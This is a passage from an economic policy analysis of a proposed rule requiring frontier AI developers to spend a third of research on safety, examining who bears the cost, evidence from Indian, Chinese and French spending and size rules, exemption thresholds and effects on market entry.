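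Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October for a planned listing on Nasdaq, is the best source on a single developer. Gan finds from the filing's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

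If all of that 73 percent were research, and 6 percent of it were safety work as in Anthropic's July estimate, the company would have about 69 units of capability work and 4 of safety work. A one-third floor would require 34 units of safety work, and the 30 additional units are more than the 27 that serve paying customers. This calculation overstates the problem, because some of the 73 percent serves free users, and a developer would probably cut service to them before cutting service to paying customers. With the 2025 figures, the floor would leave paying customers about 13 of their 38 units.

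Using the 2026 accounts, Gan concludes that capability research should pay for extra safety work, because the share is 73 percent and the conclusion would change only below 64 percent. The margin is small, and the true share could be below 64 percent if free users and internal use are excluded.

Anthropic might well choose differently. It says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company sells less compute than customers would buy so that it can keep more for research, and therefore that it values research above the revenue it forgoes. A company with those priorities would try to protect capability work and meet the floor at the expense of customers or investors. A regulator who wanted slower development would therefore need a second rule. The AI Futures Project's plan includes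 one, a minimum share of compute for customers alongside the minimum for safety. If a developer had to protect customers' share and could not buy more compute, it could meet the safety floor only by cutting capability work.

### Prices and rationing

Compute that serves paying customers earns far more than it costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion. If at most 27 percent of the $8.945 billion, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers, each of those dollars brought in at least $6.70 on average. The last dollar presumably brings in less than that. Even so, a developer that could buy more compute at the market price would rather do that than take compute away from paying customers.

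Customers are therefore most at risk in the first year or two of a law, when developers are still using chips they ordered before it. A long notice period would shift the cost from customers to investors, because developers could order the extra compute before the law took effect.

When developers have less compute to sell, they can raise prices or ration. The effect on prices depends on the elasticity of demand. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that put the short-run elasticity just above one for tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill customers. If it were exactly one, cutting supply from 45 units to 25 would raise prices by 80 percent and leave revenue unchanged, so customers would pay for the whole floor. With an elasticity of two, prices would rise by 34 percent and revenue would fall by 25 percent, so customers and investors would share the cost.

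This arithmetic assumes that every supplier cuts back at once. If only one did, its customers could move to a rival, so the price increase would be much smaller and the lost revenue much larger. The arithmetic also compares prices with and without the law at a given moment. Customers' compute would still double every six months in the example, so they might experience the floor as a slower fall in prices.

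Business customers were already complaining about costs in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, which found that "the value didn't arrive." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. These complaints fit poorly with an elasticity near one, which would mean that customers cut their use only slightly more than proportionally in response to an 80 percent price rise. They may respond more strongly over a year or two than in the short run.

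Developers can also pass the cost on to customers without changing their prices, by tightening usage limits, slowing answers or weakening free versions. This would not show up in a survey of prices.

### Investors

Investors could in principle pay for the whole floor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. With the same rough split as above, meeting the floor without reducing compute for capability work or customers would have required about 30 percent more compute, at a cost of $2.7 billion over those six months.

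Anthropic could afford this for a while, but it would have cost 16 percent of revenue. The company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, so the extra cost would have turned the profit into a loss. The cost would also double every six months if compute doubled at that rate.

Anthropic has little room to save elsewhere. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. A month later, Mowshowitz put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Customers can leave at any time while these commitments stay in place, so weaker demand would reduce its margins (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A safety floor would add another cost that is hard to cut in a bad year, although, because the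 floor is a ratio, the required spending would fall if the developer reduced its research.

New investors would put up the extra money only if they expected to earn it back, so future customers would have to cover it. Existing shareholders can't avoid the cost this way. If the law lowers expected profits, their shares lose value as soon as investors learn of it.

Raising more money became harder in late 2026. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) described worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Investors who doubt that the next billion dollars of chips will pay for itself will be less willing to finance another $300 million of safety compute on top of that. By December, capability research and customers might have borne the cost of a safety spending floor that investors would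 have covered in early 2026.

### How firms met spending rules in India and China

Since 2014, India has required companies above certain thresholds of size or profit to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility, or explain why they did not. The requirement covers charitable and social projects rather than research. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) examines how companies responded.

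Shareholders seem to have paid. The government first announced the rule in August 2010, when investors still expected a strict obligation. Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies just above the profit threshold with companies just below it, and found that the announcement lowered the value of the affected companies by 2.6 to 3.3 percent. A permanent cost of 2 percent of profits should lower a company's value by about 2 percent, so investors treated the spending as almost worthless to the company and may also have expected paperwork costs. The loss fell mainly on companies that advertised little and so had less to gain from a good reputation.

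A safety floor would probably spread its cost more widely than the Indian rule does. The Indian rule requires a share of profit, so a company owes nothing extra for expanding a project that only breaks even, and an unprofitable company owes nothing. Requiring a share of research spending would make each additional project more expensive, and a developer would owe the full amount even if it had large losses. Unlike the Indian companies, developers would therefore have a reason to cut research or raise prices.

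The rule increased total social spending, but some companies cut theirs. For the 100 largest companies, Dharmapala and Khanna could compare spending before and after the law took effect. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent raised their spending, and those that had spent more reduced it towards 2 percent, but the increases outweighed the cuts. Tests suggested that the cuts were not just a return to normal after unusually high spending. Fewer of the affected companies advertised after the law. This suggests that some paid for social projects with money they would have spent on advertising, which serves a similar purpose.

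A low safety floor could backfire in the same way. Suppose two developers have equal research budgets, and one spends 12 percent on safety and the other 2 percent, for an average of 7 percent. A 5 percent floor would raise the average if only the second developer responded, but the average would fall to 5 percent if the first treated the floor as the new standard and cut back to it. A floor of one third carries much less of this risk, since no developer is known to spend anywhere near that much on safety. The risk could increase if safety work were defined so broadly that some developers already exceeded the floor.

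China has offered a tax cut to companies whose research spending reaches a threshold. Since 2008, companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises have paid 15 percent corporate income tax instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a company must spend at least 3, 4 or 6 percent of its revenue on research, depending on its size, with the highest threshold for the smallest companies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded.

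Many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold. In 2011 the tax cut raised reported research by 25 percent among large companies, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, a sign that companies had moved existing costs into the research category. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled.

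If developers relabelled at the same rate under a one-third floor, about 6 of the 25 units of safety work in the customer-funded example would be reported but not done. Neither customers nor investors would pay for those units. The Chinese companies had to pass a special audit to get the tax cut, so the estimate already allows for some enforcement. But an auditor can recognize office costs more easily than capability research labelled as safety.

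Chen and colleagues also found that where companies can relabel other spending as research, a threshold may encourage real research more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit. With a threshold, the authorities can concentrate their audits on the few companies that apply, whereas with a credit they have to spread the same effort over every company that does research. A safety floor would have a similar advantage if it covered only the few frontier developers.

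### Shifting safety work along the supply chain

A developer can also reduce the cost of a rule by leaving safety work to someone else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can make the product safer at its own expense, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

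For example, in the simplest version of their model, each company earns $1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and its cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds half a unit, which costs it 25 cents. The product then has one unit of safety, so each company earns $1 and is left with 75 cents.

If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 0.8 units of safety, the model builder can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The model builder then earns 80 cents at no cost, which is more than 75 cents. The specialist pays 64 cents to add all 0.8 units and keeps 16 cents, so it stays in business. The rule was meant to raise safety, but it lowers it from 1 unit to 0.8. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer as calling such a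 rule a tool for the model builder to "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist."

Stronger standards for both companies can leave each of them better off. If the model builder must add a full unit of safety and the specialist must bring the total to two, each pays $1 and earns $2, so each keeps $1 instead of 75 cents. Without the rule, neither would go that far, because it would pay the full cost of its extra safety work and receive only half the benefit. Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in a fuller version in which the companies also choose how well the product performs.

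A safety floor on frontier developers would apply to the model builder, so it would avoid the arrangement that backfires. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard for the model builder alone makes all three products slightly safer. But their standards set how safe a product must be, while a floor sets only how much a developer must spend. A developer could meet the floor with long-term research while cutting back on the testing and documentation its business customers rely on, especially if those didn't count as safety work. The customers would then have to do that work themselves or go without it.

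## Effects on large, small and diversified developers

A safety floor would require the same percentage from every developer, but how hard it is to meet would depend on where a company's money comes from, how much safety work it already does, how close its models are to the frontier and how large its budget is. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but those just below the cutoff would then have a reason to stay below it.

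### Four developers under one floor

Suppose a law requires a third of AI research spending to go to safety. The table applies this rule to four imaginary companies. The specialized frontier developer, from the earlier examples, spends $10 billion a year, $5.4 billion of it on research. The diversified company has a larger AI budget and a very profitable business outside AI, such as advertising. The open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. The adapter trains no large models and adjusts other companies' models for a particular use, such as drafting contracts.

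| Developer | AI research | Safety share now | Cut in capability work if the research budget is fixed | Extra cost of keeping all capability work | Yearly profit before the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified company | $15 billion | 6% | 29% | $6.15 billion | $100 billion |
| Specialized frontier developer | $5.4 billion | 9.3% | 27% | $1.95 billion | $1 billion |
| Open-weight developer | $600 million | 3% | 31% | $273 million | none |
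| Adapter | $20 million | 5% | 30% | $8.5 million | $10 million |

If their research budgets are fixed, the four companies lose nearly the same share of their capability work. They differ much more in their ability to avoid this loss by increasing those budgets.

The diversified company could keep all its capability work by spending about 6 percent of its profit. It could otherwise have invested that money elsewhere or paid it to shareholders, so managers who looked only at returns might still cut research that the higher cost made unprofitable. But they would not have to persuade outside investors to finance work those investors may not value. Doing the same would take almost twice the specialized developer's profit, so it would have to raise money, take compute from customers or slow its research.

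A diversified company can also more easily book AI research under another division. If it classified $3 billion of its $15 billion AI research budget as work on advertising software, a one-third safety requirement would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion. A company that only develops AI has no other division to assign the work to. But a requirement based on all research spending would hurt the diversified company most. If it spent $50 billion on research of every kind, it would have to spend $16.7 billion on safety, which is more than its whole AI research budget.

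An open-weight developer can pass little of the requirement's cost on to customers. If it raised its prices, they could get the same model from another company that had downloaded it. It also can't count much user monitoring as safety spending, because most use happens on other people's machines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers of open models may not even know how people use them. The money would therefore come from capability work or from whoever finances the company. Careful testing before release is still worthwhile, because a developer can't withdraw weights that others have copied, but most of the benefit goes to the public rather than the developer.

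The floor's effect on the adapter depends almost entirely on how the regulator defines safety work. If the adapter spends $6 million of its $20 million budget on checking outputs for errors, and the regulator accepts that as safety work along with the $1 million the firm already counts, its safety share is 35 percent and the floor adds only paperwork. Under a strict definition, the adapter would have to study dangers in models it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

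### Distance from the floor and from the frontier

A high floor distinguishes less between careful and careless developers than a low one does. The next table shows how much capability work a developer with a fixed research budget would lose, depending on the share it spent on safety before the law.

| Safety share before the law | Cut under a 10% floor | Cut under a one-third floor |
|---|---|---|
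| 2% | 8% | 32% |
| 6% | 4% | 29% |
| 12% | none | 24% |
| 20% | none | 17% |

Under a 10 percent floor, a developer that spends 2 percent on safety loses about twice as much capability work as one that spends 6 percent. Under a one-third floor, the two lose almost the same amount, because both are so far below it. Only Anthropic has published its share, so nobody can say how widely developers differ. The share is also a poor measure of how careful a developer is. A developer that found a cheap way to make its models safe would have a low share and have to cut more capability work than a wasteful rival.

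Developers behind the frontier may benefit less from the required safety work. If leading companies publish their findings, a follower can learn which dangers appear at a given level of capability, and which defences work, before its own models reach that level. Some of its required research would then repeat their work. If the last dollar of safety work is worth 50 cents to a leader and 25 cents to a follower, then under the implicit tax formula a one-third floor costs the leader 25 cents per dollar of capability work and the follower 37.5 cents.

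This argument for a lighter burden on followers has limits. Leaders may keep their safety research secret, and a defence designed for one model may fail on another. A follower may also be close behind the leaders or pose risks of its own. The California report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. A floor that rose with a model's measured capability would spare true followers without relying on company size, although the first developer to reach each level would still do research that others could copy.

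### Fixed costs and small budgets

Some costs of a safety floor would not shrink with the budget. A developer would have to label its spending, keep records and pay an auditor. If this cost $2 million a year, it would use up 0.04 percent of the specialized developer's research budget and 10 percent of the adapter's.

Safety research teams also need a minimum size to be useful. If a worthwhile team needs ten people and some compute, and costs $8 million a year, a one-third floor would fund one only at a company with a research budget of at least $24 million. The adapter, with $6.7 million to spend, would have too few people to be effective and would get little for its money. A law could largely avoid this by letting small companies count payments to outside evaluators or a shared research institute toward the requirement.

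Companies with very large budgets, by contrast, may run out of good safety work to fund. The diversified company would have to spend $5 billion a year on safety even if it held its research budget constant. There may be too few experienced safety researchers to use that money well, and the company would probably spend most of it on compute for less promising experiments. If its last safety dollar were worth 20 cents and a smaller developer's were worth 60, its implicit tax would be 40 cents, twice the smaller developer's 20.

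A fixed percentage burdens small companies much less than the usual alternative, a list of duties. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a list in its Advanced AI Framework in June. A developer would have to publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had complied, report on its risks at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator, run a security program and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Security costs would vary with the size of the danger, but much of the rest would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

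If the list cost $30 million a year, it would take 0.6 percent of the specialized developer's research budget, 5 percent of the open-weight developer's, and 150 percent of the adapter's. A company that spent less than $90 million a year on research would pay less under a one-third floor than under the list. Above that, the list would be cheaper, by billions of dollars for the largest developers.

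A percentage requirement is easier on small developers, but the danger from their models does not shrink in proportion to their budgets. Properly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same whoever trained it. A third of a small budget may not pay for that test, whereas a list of duties would guarantee that it is done. Anthropic instead exempts smaller developers from its list of duties altogether.

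### The 50-employee line in France

French labor law provides the best evidence on how companies respond to rules that start at a certain size. A company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of about 2.2 million companies a year to estimate the cost of these duties. Its main estimates are for manufacturers in 2000.

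The method relies on the number of companies normally falling along a smooth curve as size increases. In France the curve breaks at 50 employees. There are too many companies with 49 employees or slightly fewer, and too few with 50 to about 58. Above that size, there are still fewer companies than the curve for smaller companies would predict. A one-time cost of reaching 50 employees could explain the gap just after 49, but the shortage of larger companies suggests a cost that grows with every worker and keeps even large companies smaller than they would otherwise be.

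Garicano and colleagues conclude that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Reaching 50 workers raised a company's costs by only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, yet that was enough to produce a visible cluster of companies at 49. They estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of French GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small companies gained because the duties reduced large companies' demand for labor, which lowered wages. Developers exempt from a safety floor could gain in a similar way if covered developers cut their capability teams and bid less for researchers and chips.

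*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rules as a one-time payment when a company first reaches 50 employees, followed by a continuing payroll tax. A safety floor would have a similar structure, since a developer would set up its accounting once and then meet the required share every year. The one-time part seems to matter less than the continuing part in France. Garicano and colleagues found that companies that had previously been above the threshold also bunched at 49 employees, which they would have had little reason to do if most of the cost were a one-time payment they had already made.

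A size threshold can also discourage innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007. The share of companies with patents rose with company size but dropped just below the 50-employee threshold. The drop could have had other causes, so they also looked at 20,640 manufacturers that exported and measured how demand changed in the foreign markets each one already served. When a company's market grew by 10 percent, its patents increased by about 1.1 percent on average. Companies with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase.

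Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 percent. Other methods give a tax of between 1 and 5 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies above the line, which innovate less because growth is worth less to them, rather than from companies that stop at 49. The fall was confined to minor patents. A company that expected a large advance had little reason to stop at 49, because the advance would carry it far past the line.

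*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) seriously challenges the usual reading of the pile-up. It compared the size that companies stated on their tax returns with the size implied by payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll records. The share of companies that understated their size rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees tended to leave out one, those with 51 left out two, and so on. The share of companies that had a works council or tried to elect one also followed the stated size, rising from about 25 percent to 60 percent once that number passed 49.

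Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because France had about one inspector for every 100 companies with ten or more employees. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, since their method relies more on the lower curve far above the line than on the spike. But Askenazy and colleagues object that such estimates assume companies above the line obey the rules, when many seem to avoid them. The 3.4 percent figure therefore looks doubtful. The drop in innovation is harder to explain by false headcounts alone, because a company that lies about its size has no obvious reason to stop patenting.

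### Drawing an exemption line

Exempting very small developers would result in little lost safety work. With a fixed research budget, a one-third floor would require the adapter to spend an extra $5.7 million a year on safety. A hundred such companies would together add $570 million, less than half of the $1.3 billion that the specialized developer alone would add. Exempting all hundred would avoid a 30 percent cut in their capability work and save the regulator a hundred audits.

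A spending threshold causes problems for developers near it. Suppose the floor applies only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer with a research budget of exactly $1 billion that devotes 6 percent to safety spends $940 million on capability work. If its budget grows slightly, it must raise its safety spending from $60 million to $333 million, which leaves $667 million for capability work. Its capability spending returns to $940 million only when its research budget reaches $1.41 billion.

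A developer that places no value on the extra safety work would therefore either stay at $1 billion or jump past $1.41 billion. This gap is about 40 percent of its budget, proportionally twice as wide as the French one, which runs from 49 employees to about 59. The French finding on minor patents suggests that a developer just under the line would turn down modest expansions but still go ahead with a training run large enough to make crossing worthwhile.

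Lawmakers can remove the jump by giving every developer an allowance, so that the one-third requirement applies only to spending above $1 billion.

| AI research budget | Safety work required with a simple exemption | Safety work required with an allowance |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | none | none |
| $1.1 billion | $367 million | $33 million |
| $2.0 billion | $667 million | $333 million |
| $5.4 billion | $1.80 billion | $1.47 billion |
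| $10.0 billion | $3.33 billion | $3.00 billion |

The allowance reduces required safety spending by $333 million for each developer well above the line. A developer with a $2 billion research budget has to spend only a sixth of it on safety, so an allowance suits a law aimed mainly at the very largest companies. Developers above the line would still have to put a third of each additional research dollar into safety, which would still discourage growth somewhat.

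A developer with $1.8 billion of research could also split into two companies with $900 million each, and neither would owe anything under either system. In the French data, the break at 50 also appears among companies that belong to no group, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. But Garicano and colleagues found a weaker break when they added up the employees of all the companies in a group, which may mean that some groups kept their subsidiaries small on purpose.

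The remedy is to count companies under common ownership as one. That would not catch an independent laboratory that does most of its research under contract for a single customer, so a law might need to count research toward the company that pays for it as well as the one that does it. Splitting would be harder for AI developers than for most companies in one respect, because a large training run needs a great deal of compute in one project. They could more easily move the earlier experiments to a separate company.

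### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, and only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework allows for a later threshold based on capability, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the thresholds would cover only a small number of companies. This narrow scope is intentional, and in a separate statement on transparency rules, Anthropic argued for covering only established frontier developers, to avoid burdening startups and smaller developers whose models carry little risk of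 catastrophe.

Of the four imaginary companies, the diversified and specialized developers would meet both conditions. The open-weight developer would be exempt as long as its AI revenue stayed below $500 million, even if it trained a model with far more than 10^25 operations, and it could increase its research spending by two thirds before reaching the spending limit. The adapter would meet neither condition, and it would stay exempt even with $2 billion of revenue if it never trained a large model itself. This would give a successful adapter a reason to keep buying models from others, which could affect how many companies start developing frontier models.

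The framework's thresholds were designed for a list of duties and would work less well for a spending floor. A developer that crosses the $1 billion line would face perhaps $30 million of new costs from the list, using the earlier guess. A one-third floor would require $273 million of additional safety work from a developer that had been spending 6 percent on safety, so the incentive to stay just below the line would be about nine times as strong. The line and the floor would also both depend on research spending, so a developer that understated it would lower the required amount and might avoid the requirement altogether.

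*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* opposes relying on developer size, because a size threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model. It also advises against using training compute alone, and accepts it at most as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. Anthropic's combination does not rely on compute alone, but it can still miss a small company with a dangerous model. A developer must meet both conditions, so adding the money test can only reduce the number of companies covered.

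### How many developers a compute threshold would catch

Without the money test, a line at 10^25 operations would cover more and smaller developers every year, partly because a company could cross it for a small fraction of the $1 billion in Anthropic's spending test. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and quotes Dario Amodei's statement that the model cost "a few $10M's to train".

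Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute. They project the world's total AI compute, assume that 30 to 40 percent of it goes to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations, with a middle estimate of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Both studies count mainly well-known models, so the true numbers are probably higher.

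A spending floor applies to companies, however, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the models, and the other nine developers included Mistral, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A compute threshold alone would therefore have subjected companies with very different AI budgets to the same requirement, although auditing a dozen developers is still manageable.

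A threshold can also move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady and exempt companies that fall behind. But a developer could also become exempt because a rival had trained a bigger model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before.

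Developers can stay below either kind of compute threshold without giving up much capability. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing Pistillo and Villalobos, says a developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or let the finished model use more compute when it answers. Misreporting is another option, as it was for French employers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. A regulator could compare reported figures with chip purchases and electricity bills, much as Askenazy and colleagues compared tax returns with payroll records.

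## Entry barriers and market concentration

A company that wants to join the leading AI developers has to pay for a great deal of capability work before it has anything to sell. Requiring it to spend at least a third of its budget on safety would add to that expense when it finds money hardest to raise. How much this deters newcomers depends on how established developers spend their own budgets and how close to the frontier the newcomers want to start.

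### The entry calculation

Let F be the capability spending a newcomer needs before it can compete. A one-third floor raises its research outlay to at least 1.5F. The newcomer should go ahead if

p × V > research outlay

where p is its chance of success and V is the value of the profits it would then earn.

At the frontier, F runs to tens of billions of dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, so $20 billion is a reasonable round figure for a year of comparable research. Suppose success is worth $100 billion and, without a law, the newcomer would spend 10 cents on safety for every dollar of capability work, like the developer in the earlier examples.

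| Case | Capability work | Safety work | Total outlay | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | $20.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $22.0 billion | 22% |
| Floor, rivals keep all their capability work | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $30.0 billion | 30% |
| Floor, rivals cut capability work by 27% | $14.7 billion | $7.3 billion | $22.0 billion | 22% |
| Floor, newcomer exempt, rivals keep all their capability work | $20.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $22.0 billion | 22% |

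The second and third rows differ because F is only the spending needed to keep up with rivals. If established developers have fixed research budgets and cut their capability work by 27 percent, keeping up costs 27 percent less, which cancels the cost of the floor. The barrier rises only if they maintain their capability work by spending more in total. John Sutton made the related point in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) that when companies compete by outspending one another on research, a bigger market can lead to bigger budgets instead of more companies.

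A textbook model gives a rough idea of how the second row would affect concentration. Identical companies compete on quantity, and new ones enter until the next would lose money. If demand is a straight line, each company's profit before research spending is A/(n + 1)², where n is the number of companies and A measures the size of the market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* counts five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. In the model, a market with room for exactly five companies at an outlay of $22 billion each has room for only four at $30 billion in the long run. Companies already at the frontier have spent much of their money and would not necessarily leave, so the effect would fall first on newcomers.

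A newcomer also has to meet the floor while repeating some work that established developers did before the law existed. The economist George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that newcomers bear and established companies do not. By that definition, this disadvantage is the main barrier the floor creates, and it would fade quickly. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, three quarters of its total compute spending to date falls within the latest twelve months. A year after the law took effect, Anthropic too would therefore have done three quarters of its compute spending under the floor.

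### Exemptions and borrowed methods

An exemption for small companies would not help this newcomer, because $20 billion puts it far above any threshold under discussion. It would need an exemption based on age, such as one covering a company's first three years. But then the developer with the least experience of dangerous models would be the only one with no duty to study them, and established companies could set up new companies to claim the exemption.

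Deferral is a compromise in which the newcomer would owe the full $10 billion of safety work but could do it three years later, when it may have revenue. If its investors expect a 15 percent annual return, the deferred work costs $6.6 billion in today's money, and the newcomer needs a 27 percent chance of success instead of 30 percent. But the safety work would come after the models it was meant to make safe.

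Under a spending floor, the newcomer would save little by copying other companies' safety methods. Suppose the established developers publish their tests and training methods, and the newcomer can adapt them for $1 billion. Under a law that required proof of safety, it might then spend $21 billion in total. Under the floor it still has to spend $30 billion, because the floor requires a set amount of spending rather than proof of safety. The extra $9 billion might pay for valuable new research or repeat others' work.

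If payments to other developers counted as safety spending, newcomers could meet the floor by buying safety methods from their rivals. An established developer with $20 billion of capability work would have to add $8 billion of safety work to reach the floor. If it sold a $2 billion package of safety tools to each of three newcomers, it would recover three quarters of the $8 billion. A regulator could prevent this by refusing to count such payments, or by paying for shared methods that anyone could use.

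### Falling costs behind the frontier, rising costs at it

A newcomer that only aims to match an older model can lower its costs by waiting. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If F fell that fast, the $30 billion outlay would drop to $2.3 billion in a year, and waiting about six weeks would cancel the extra cost of the floor.

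That is probably too optimistic, because the estimate covers the cost of running models, not developing them. The decline also slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. At the slower rate, the newcomer would wait 2.4 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year on two sets of mathematics problems. At 3.2-fold, the wait would be just over three months. For development costs, a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold a year, but a commenter thinks even the 16-fold to 26-fold declines in part of its data are overestimates.

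Waiting to enter the market reduces a company's revenue as well as its costs, because competitors pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Still, entry just behind the frontier has been common. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that 11 developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 during 2024. A safety-spending floor that added a few months to such projects would make them less profitable but would not rule them out.

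At the frontier, F is rising. If it quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, the floor adds as much to a newcomer's outlay as 2.7 months of growth. A company that could afford to enter only without the floor would therefore soon be priced out anyway. Few companies can consider entering, with or without the floor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, although a newcomer can rent compute instead of building.

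### Why established companies might want a costly rule

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Oliver Williamson had already analyzed an example from the coal industry in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968). In the 1950s the largest American coal companies and the miners' union agreed on a common wage for the industry. Large mines had more machinery and needed fewer workers for each ton of coal, so a high wage hurt small mines more. If, for example, the wage added $1 a ton to a large mine's costs and $2 to a small mine's, and small mines set the market price, the price would rise by $2 and the large mine would earn an extra dollar on each ton it still sold.

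A safety floor partly fits this pattern. An established developer with $60 billion of revenue and $20 billion of capability work would pay an extra $8 billion for safety, or 13 cents per dollar of revenue. A newcomer doing the same research with $5 billion of revenue would pay $1.60 per dollar. But research is a fixed cost. Unlike a wage, which raises the cost of each ton of coal, it does not raise the cost of serving each additional customer. The established developer can therefore charge more only if fewer rivals enter or rivals improve their models more slowly.

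A one-third floor is an expensive way for an established developer to keep competitors out, because the developer pays $8 billion a year for protection against companies that might never have entered the market. A list of safety duties that cost every developer $30 million a year would hinder small rivals at far lower cost to the established developer, though it would not hinder a rival with $20 billion to spend.

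The rules developers request fit this reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the company's requests, which include common testing protocols, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned behavior and evaluations before release, but not a required spending share. The article points out that large frontier developers already do everything on the list, while a smaller company would have to build a department for it. The requests don't prove that OpenAI wants to exclude competitors, since a company sincerely worried about safety might ask for the same things.

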